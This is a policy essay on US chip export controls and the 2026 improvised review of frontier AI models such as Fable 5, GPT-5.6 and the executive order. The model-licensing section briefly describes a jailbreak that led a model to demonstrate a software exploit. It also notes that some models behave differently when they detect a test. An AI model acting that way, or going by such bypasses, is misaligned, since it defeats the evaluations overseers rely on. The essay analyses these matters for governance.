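American controls on AI chips have most of the features that should make AI governance easier than pandemic response. A security agency, BIS, runs them and can skip most of the usual rulemaking procedure. One American company, Nvidia, designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the advanced ones. Politicians from both parties want to keep the best chips away from the Chinese military. If the US government has done badly even with these advantages, its failures in 2020 were probably not due to the special difficulty of fighting a virus.

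Washington designed the controls to keep China behind in AI, so even complete success would not show that it could restrain American companies. But the controls do test whether officials can write a technical rule about AI, keep it up to date and enforce it against people who would make a lot of money by breaking it.

### How a chip control works

BIS starts by defining the chips it wants to control. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

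TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits.

Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or about 5,000. Its successor, the H100, reaches about 15,800. Chips usually work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length in bits stops a maker from changing the score by quoting the speed for a different length. Exporting a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China generally requires a licence.

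*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the government reviews an export license application. BIS has nine days for a first review, after which it may refer the case to other agencies, such as the Pentagon. Those agencies have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy. BIS must decide the application or send it to the president within 90 days of receiving it. This period pauses only in a few circumstances, such as while the applicant answers a question.

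Once the chips are abroad, an inspector can carry out an end-use check by visiting the data centre and comparing serial numbers with the export records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends checking a random sample. If one chip in ten is missing, an inspector who looks for 30 randomly chosen chips has a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, chance of finding that at least one is missing.

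However, people can deceive inspectors. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that had the right labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during the inspection.

Visits are also expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest measuring how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the server sends the message, the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. A chip in Singapore might answer a server in the same city in two milliseconds, which puts it within 200 kilometres. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would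 take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply does not prove that a chip has moved, because the network may be congested, and the method cannot find a chip that is still in its box.

The last step is punishment. A deliberate violation can mean up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. If a reseller can make a profit of half a shipment's value and risks only the maximum fine, smuggling is profitable on average when the chance of paying the fine is below 25 per cent. For a foreign shell company that closes after one deal, that chance may be close to zero.

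Regulators have few chip designers to watch, but many small resellers around the world handle the designers' products. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller later does with the chips unless they know it intends to divert them, although they must investigate warning signs. The law also covers foreign resellers, but American prosecutors have to get hold of them first.

### Rules and redesigns

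The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022 as an interim final rule. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and chipmaking equipment, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). At first a chip needed a licence only if it passed the performance threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the connection to 400 and legally sold the modified chips, the A800 and H800, in China.

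BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection-speed test. It also added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, to stop buyers from getting around the threshold by combining many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,370, just under one of the new limits, 2,400. The virus also changed after governments responded to it, but variants such as Delta were not designed by anyone to fit a gap in the rules.

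A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much more ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries and introduced controls on the weights of some closed AI models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

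It took 18 months to do so. Meanwhile, the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, although nobody was enforcing it. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices were. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations, so exporters asked whether it still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Before then, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could have argued for a year that exporters needed no licence to supply it.

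Trade talks with China led BIS to suspend another rule. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people that need a licence to receive American goods, and it usually refuses to grant one. On 30 September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by anyone on the list. Days later China tightened its control of rare-earth exports, which many industries depend on, and cited the rule as part of its justification. Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce in October, and BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register (2025)). According to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg News report carried by Transport Topics, staff had warned beforehand that the rule would be hard to implement, but a person familiar with the bureau disputed this.

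In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how officials would judge applications for chips up to the level of the H200, but did not raise the threshold at which a chip needs a licence. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse these applications, and would now decide case by case.

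The replacement for the Diffusion Rule came in November 2026 and addressed a much older gap. BIS had treated cloud computing as outside its rules since 2009, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in another country. This was still legal four years after the first chip controls and ten months after the House passed a bill to stop it.

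Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that data centres linked in a network count as one, and that those already providing this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company based in the United States. It took effect on 19 November, and BIS will take comments until January.

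Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called this the first policy response to a scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just lost his job. Lawyers had expected a rule on remote access for some time, so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its content. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the agency's own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Decisions had moved up to the White House, as they tend to in an emergency, and the agency with the expertise was saying publicly that it had not written the rule.

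### The agency's record

Much of the criticism of BIS comes from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. In July 2026 she sent the Commerce Department a letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), accusing BIS of having almost stopped working. Although an opposition senator has an incentive to choose damaging figures, several of these come from the agency's own annual reports, and other sources support the general picture.

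| Measure | Before | After | Who supplies the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to process a licence application | 38 days (2023) | 62 days (2025) | Senate Banking Committee |
| Applications processed | Nearly 38,000 (fiscal 2023) | 30,500 (fiscal 2025) | Transport Topics for 2023, Senate Banking Committee for 2025 |
| BIS staff | About 530 (2024) | About 430, a fall of 19% | Transport Topics, from federal personnel data* |
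| Additions to the Entity List | 465 (2023) | None from 9 October 2025 to late July 2026 | Senate Banking Committee |

*The data give a loss of 101 people, or 19 per cent. The totals follow from those two numbers.

The 62-day average is less certain than the rest, because Warren cites a Politico article for it alongside older official reports. But chipmakers' own data also show long waits, averaging 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain.

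CSIS found much longer delays when it surveyed exporters in early 2026. More than half said their average wait was over 180 days, twice the legal limit, and a third said it was over 300. The survey covered only 31 companies, recruited through industry associations that want faster licences, so the answers probably overstate the typical delay. Several respondents said BIS had been an exemplary agency but had recently broken down.

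The administration's defenders have three explanations. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 per cent fall in applications had reduced the number of licences processed in 2025. The shutdown took up about 12 per cent of the year. If BIS did nothing during that time, these two causes could explain the entire fall of roughly 25 per cent that Bloomberg reported for the year, since 0.85 × 0.88 is about 0.75.

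But they cannot explain the longer waits. A fall in applications should shorten the queue, and the shutdown began on 1 October, after the chipmakers had recorded their 76-day average. Multiplying the number of applications handled per day by the days each one took, using the table's figures, gives an average of about 4,000 open cases in 2023 and about 5,200 in 2025, even though BIS handled a fifth fewer applications in 2025.

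The third explanation is that officials are deliberately taking more care. A White House spokesman said the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" licences were over. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, has reportedly insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS handles about 120 applications per working day, so spending just five minutes on each would take him ten hours a day. Closer review of chips for China makes sense, but officials have much less reason to hold up routine exports to Canada. The person familiar with the bureau said tighter control from above had not caused a backlog.

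Kessler also reportedly told frustrated companies to call him to get a licence approved. Some firms told CSIS that they had hired lawyers with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. This favours large companies with well-connected lawyers and is a step towards regulatory capture.

Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 per cent for fiscal 2026, mostly to hire hundreds of enforcement staff rather than people who write rules and review licences. The administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, nearly double the 2026 budget. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also describes BIS as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

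Its penalties can be large. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The penalty was about a quarter of the value of the sales but more than twice the estimated profit. In 2025 Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to pay more than $140 million for supplying a Chinese military university. Neither case involved smuggled AI chips.

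### Smuggling and the Nvidia affair

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The width of that range shows how little the US government knows about where chips go after they leave the country.

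Prosecutors have won some cases. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. A Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty. The same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

Enforcement within the Commerce Department may have been much weaker. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and others interfered so much that investigators began taking their cases to the FBI. Dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chips almost stopped in 2025, according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. An earlier story, CBS News' *Inside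 Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), reported former officials' similar complaints of "chaos" and "micromanaging". These allegations come from people who may have left on bad terms, but if true, they would explain how prosecutions could continue while the agency with the most expertise did less.

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

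At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang admitted that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with export controls. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the chips went astray "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer." Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, where computers often stayed in boxes for weeks or months. Huang said he eventually got the impression that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to inspect all the computers, and Nvidia's chief lawyer stopped further sales. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but it and the Justice Department are still investigating.

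In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, McQue (2026) reported a different suspicion, that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to its chips. Selling such access was generally legal until November 2026. The new rule includes claims about the legality of earlier arrangements, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. If the suspicion is correct, Chinese companies may have obtained a lot of computing power without anyone smuggling chips.

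Senators from both parties attacked Huang at the hearing. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, promises to find out "who knew what and when they knew it", and Warren asks "why our government let him do that." The administration had openly helped Nvidia. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Trump called Huang twice while he was out of office, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. Huang also told senators that he had given $25 million for Trump's White House ballroom.

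The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear on 17 December. Congress is also considering two bipartisan bills. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, and the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales to China and other adversaries. The scandal thus led to a rule within days and revived bills that had been pending for months. Wilson's account of entrepreneurial politics would predict this response, but officials who wait for scandals will usually act late.

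### Nearly 900,000 licensed chips

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published export licence records that BIS normally keeps secret. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approvals cover more than six times as many chips as the median estimate of the number smuggled in all of 2024.

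CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that some of the chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but notes that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

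It is also unclear how many of the chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". The Chinese government has at times discouraged its companies from buying American chips, partly to help domestic suppliers, so some customers may never have taken delivery.

### Have the controls limited China's computing power?

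It is hard to say how much computing power China would have had without the controls, but the evidence suggests that Chinese companies have been short of it. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese customers have also smuggled chips and rented them abroad, which they probably would not have done if they could have bought equally good ones at home.

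According to licence records, BIS approved only about 26 per cent of the chips that companies asked to send to China. Some of the 3.4 million chips may never have had a serious buyer, since a company that expects to receive a quarter of what it requests has a reason to ask for more. Even so, demand was probably well above the number approved.

The clearest measure of the overall gap is a 2025 survey of large AI supercomputers by the research group Epoch AI. It found about 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The controls may have contributed to that difference, but American companies were also spending far more on data centres than Chinese ones. The survey covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies have good reasons to hide what they own.

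Limiting China's computing power also does not necessarily hold back its AI. DeepSeek trained V3, a model whose quality surprised many Americans, on about 2,000 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 rule. Huang argued in May 2025 that the controls had failed because they had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but domestic production will probably grow faster if Chinese companies cannot rely on American supplies.

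The controls probably made advanced chips scarcer and more expensive in China, at least until the end of 2025. The 2026 licences may have undone much of that. If customers took delivery of all the approved chips, China would have received more than four times as many in six months as Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year. However, both totals include some chips that are much less powerful than others.

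### Unable or unwilling

BIS is short of capacity. It cannot inspect every data centre in South-East Asia, it has lost experienced licensing officers, and the November rule adds five more countries to the remaining officers' work. In these respects it resembles the small CDC laboratory that made the first test kits. Like the FDA in February 2020, it also lacks basic information, because it does not know where many of the chips are.

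But most of the larger failures came from choices. If additions to the Entity List had fallen in proportion to staff, BIS would have made about 375 a year instead of 465. It made none for more than nine months. Reuters reported that the administration had held off adding over 100 companies that officials considered security risks. A staff shortage cannot explain a complete stop that began around the time of the truce with China.

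The H200 licences were also deliberate, and approving nearly 900,000 chips takes more work than leaving a ban in place. If the former officials who spoke to CBS are right, superiors held back investigators who were able to pursue smugglers. Even the licensing delays were partly self-inflicted, because they followed a months-long pause the new administration ordered in early 2025 and the decision to give Kessler so much control.

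In the testing shortage of 2020, the FDA faced a sudden flood of applications and corrected its worst mistakes within weeks, whereas BIS became slower as applications fell. Gain-of-function research is a closer parallel. In both cases the government stopped something risky for about three years, let some of it resume because officials valued the benefits, and tightened the rules again only after a political change or a scandal. The chip controls therefore lend more support to Soares's doubt that governments would keep restricting something valuable than to Yudkowsky's view that governments are unpredictably incompetent. Anyone who knew that Trump wanted a trade deal and that Nvidia wanted to sell to China could have predicted most of what happened in 2025.

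The controls are also evidence against the strongest form of pessimism. Unlike the things that Sandberg thought easy to ban, these chips were badly wanted by many people. The United States still kept the best ones from being sold openly in China for more than three years, under presidents of both parties. The January 2026 rule relaxed the policy only for chips up to the level of the H200, and more advanced chips remained under the presumption of denial.

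Fear of China made the export controls possible, but it would do little to support a safety rule that limited what American companies could build. Nvidia and its customers would still have billions of dollars at stake, and they could argue that the rule would let China catch up.

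## Licensing and government review of frontier models

In June 2026 the US government held back three American frontier models: Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. No federal statute required a licence to release an AI model, and an executive order signed that month disclaimed any intention to create such a requirement. Officials therefore had to improvise most of what a licensing law would have settled in advance.

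### The parts of a licence

A licensing law for frontier models would have to define which models it covers, require tests, set a standard for passing and give officials a deadline. It would also need an appeals process and a penalty for releasing a model without permission. American drug approval has all of these. A company tests a new drug on people, usually in three phases. The last phase typically compares hundreds or thousands of patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. The FDA then aims to decide an ordinary application within ten months of accepting it. The company can dispute a refusal, and selling an unapproved drug is a crime. In spring 2026 some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press.

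The easiest definition to apply uses the amount of computing that went into training. For most language models this is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) that the model uses for each token, *D* is the number of tokens in its training data, and a token is a word or part of one. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ at which European law presumes a model to be especially risky, but below the 10²⁶ in California's law. A company can work this out before it starts training. However, computing is a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount.

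A definition based on abilities is closer to what people worry about, but officials can apply it only after testing the model. They would also have to decide what counts as one model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. A licence would have to cover the model together with its safeguards and permitted users, and any change to these would require another review. If companies needed a licence only for release, they could still use an unlicensed model internally.

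The comparison with drugs is weakest for testing. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that it affects no more than about one patient in 1,000 (three divided by the number of patients). This works because the patients resemble the people who will take the drug later. If testers make 3,000 attempts to get around a model's safeguards and all of them fail, the same calculation gives a success rate below one in 1,000, but only for attempts like theirs. Attackers will try different methods and learn from their failures, and once one succeeds, thousands of others can copy the method. Testers can also miss a dangerous ability because they used the wrong prompts or tools, and some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

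Before the release of Fable 5, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Three days after the release, the government was acting on a report from Amazon of a much narrower jailbreak.

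Nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be before a company or a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it. The first criterion would have decided the June case, in which Amazon's method led Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one software flaw. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration. Fable 5 would therefore have passed a standard based on what people could already use, but it would have failed one that forbade any bypass, as probably would every other frontier model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the first standard, but one of the eight models, Kimi K2.7, was Chinese, so withdrawing Fable 5 could not have kept that ability from China.

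A relative standard, which requires only that each new model be not much more dangerous than the last, can permit any level of danger after enough approvals. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes fixed hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with stricter safeguards at each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Biologists can assign a virus to a level because they know a lot about how it spreads and whom it kills, but there is much less evidence of that kind about loss of control.

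A longer deadline allows a more thorough review but delays release further. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every 129 days, as METR estimates, it grows by about 18 per cent in 30 days, 62 per cent in 90 days and fivefold in ten months. With a review as slow as the FDA's, a model would usually be outdated by the time it was approved.

Rules for appeals and penalties depend much less on the science, because lawyers have written them for many other industries. But an appeal is of little use to a company that doesn't know what standard it failed to meet.

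### The executive order

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its first Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns. PBS News quoted him as saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

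*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are above it. A developer can ask for that decision and then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

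The order includes a definition, a test and a time limit, but no standard for passing. It also doesn't specify what happens if the testers find something alarming. Because it covers only cyber abilities, it would miss a model that deceived its developers but wasn't good at hacking.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the events that followed starkly contradicted this clause. That is a fair political criticism, but the clause limits only what that section authorises. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

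### The Commerce Department's letters

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and received the letter requiring an export licence on 12 June. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

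Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script was querying Fable 5 roughly once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Washington time, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

The decision to send the letter received little review, or at least little visible review. Other departments review ordinary export licences, but Kessler told a House committee in July that they had not reviewed this decision because the law did not require it (S&P Global (2026)). He denied that the letter was based on a phone call. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

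Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and their replacements, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order, though it is unclear whether they reached that view by 12 June or only afterwards. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

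On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request as a sign that the policy applied to the whole industry, not just Anthropic.

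Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time. It also refused more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. OpenAI got permission for a broad release of GPT-5.6 on 8 July.

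| Step | Dates in 2026 | Time taken | What stayed unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence required for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 to 12 June | 3 days from release | What evidence officials had checked |
| Mythos 5 returned to some partners | 12 to 26 June | 14 days | How officials chose them |
| Controls lifted on both models | 12 to 30 June | 18 days | What would bring them back |
| GPT-5.6 cleared for broad release | 26 June to 8 July | 12 days | What it had to pass |
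| Voluntary framework written | 2 June to 1 August | 60 days | Most of its contents |
| First deadlines set for the White House Accord | 29 September to 3 December | 65 days | What happens if a company misses them |

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The letter contained no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, as Spencer Fane points out. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure. A company that has watched a rival lose its best product for 18 days will find it hard to refuse a voluntary review.

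### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not reveal its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The executive order had classified the test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. An official said the White House did not intend to broadcast everything unclassified. Forlini (2026) reported that several large technology companies reviewed the draft in Washington the next day. Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

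The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, but Marcus called the disclosure very partial in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models.

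Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train a model to do well on them. Secrecy about the threshold is harder to justify. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that developers might not know whether the order covered their models, and that officials could set the criteria without taking public comment.

The choice of trusted partners has the least reason to be secret. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors has an advantage, even if officials only wanted to improve its security. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party access before an election and denying it to the other. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders could not easily detect it.

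The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already do classified work and do not depend on AI companies for money. It also recommends that the government publish criteria for trusted partners, and neither change would reveal the test questions.

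### CAISI's small part

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than its role in the order suggests. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026)). According to Tech Jack Solutions, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

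CAISI cannot block a release, and the agreements are voluntary. Under the executive order, the NSA decides which models are covered, while the Commerce Department is only consulted on the frontier-model work, through CAISI's parent agency. The order doesn't say who resolves a disagreement between Commerce and the NSA about whether a model is safe to release.

Funding is also modest. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor. BIS has asked for $301 million for export enforcement alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and does not make clear how agencies would pay for some of the new work.

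Anthropic has promised to lend staff and a large amount of computing power to government testers. That would help CAISI in the short term, but it would also make the government more dependent on a company whose models it is supposed to judge. A testing body needs enough money of its own to check a developer's results without the developer's help.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump said this "constitution" would let the companies police themselves. Vance praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).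 But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to make the promises binding.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when Clayton's task force met the companies. Each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year (Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). There is no penalty for missing this deadline. Companies also agreed to January dates for board reviews and minimum standards for internal controls (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The standards are due by 31 January 2027.

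Auditors will start work before anyone has settled the standards for the controls they examine. Companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008. An auditor who expects to be replaced for reporting problems has a reason to report fewer of them. Public standards would reduce this problem because other people could tell whether an audit had been too lenient.

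Under the accord, an auditor inside a company can examine how it uses a model before release. The June order leaves this out, because the government's review begins when a developer offers a model for testing. How much the auditors help will depend on what they can see and whether they can publish it.

### State laws and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. No official has to approve a model, so a company with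 a weak plan can comply by following it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since legislated too. These laws could be short-lived, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

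Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge the Commission's decisions in court.

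The EU took more than five years to move from proposal to enforcement. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add the rules for general-purpose models partway through. A code of practice on how to comply with them came out in July 2025, two months late. The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026, and models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, but the dates for general-purpose models did not change. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to tell how it will use them.

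None of these systems has all the parts of a licence:

| Part | US executive order | Commerce letters | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Secret cyber threshold | Two named models | Above 10²⁶ operations | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ |
| Test | Secret government test | None specified | Developer's own | Developer's own, with Commission checks |
| Standard for passing | None | None published | Developer's own plan | Legal duties, with a voluntary code |
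| Time limit for review | Up to 30 days | None | No review before release | No approval before release |
| Appeal | No rights under the order | None in the letters | Courts | Courts |
| Penalty | None | Export-control penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Speed and published standards

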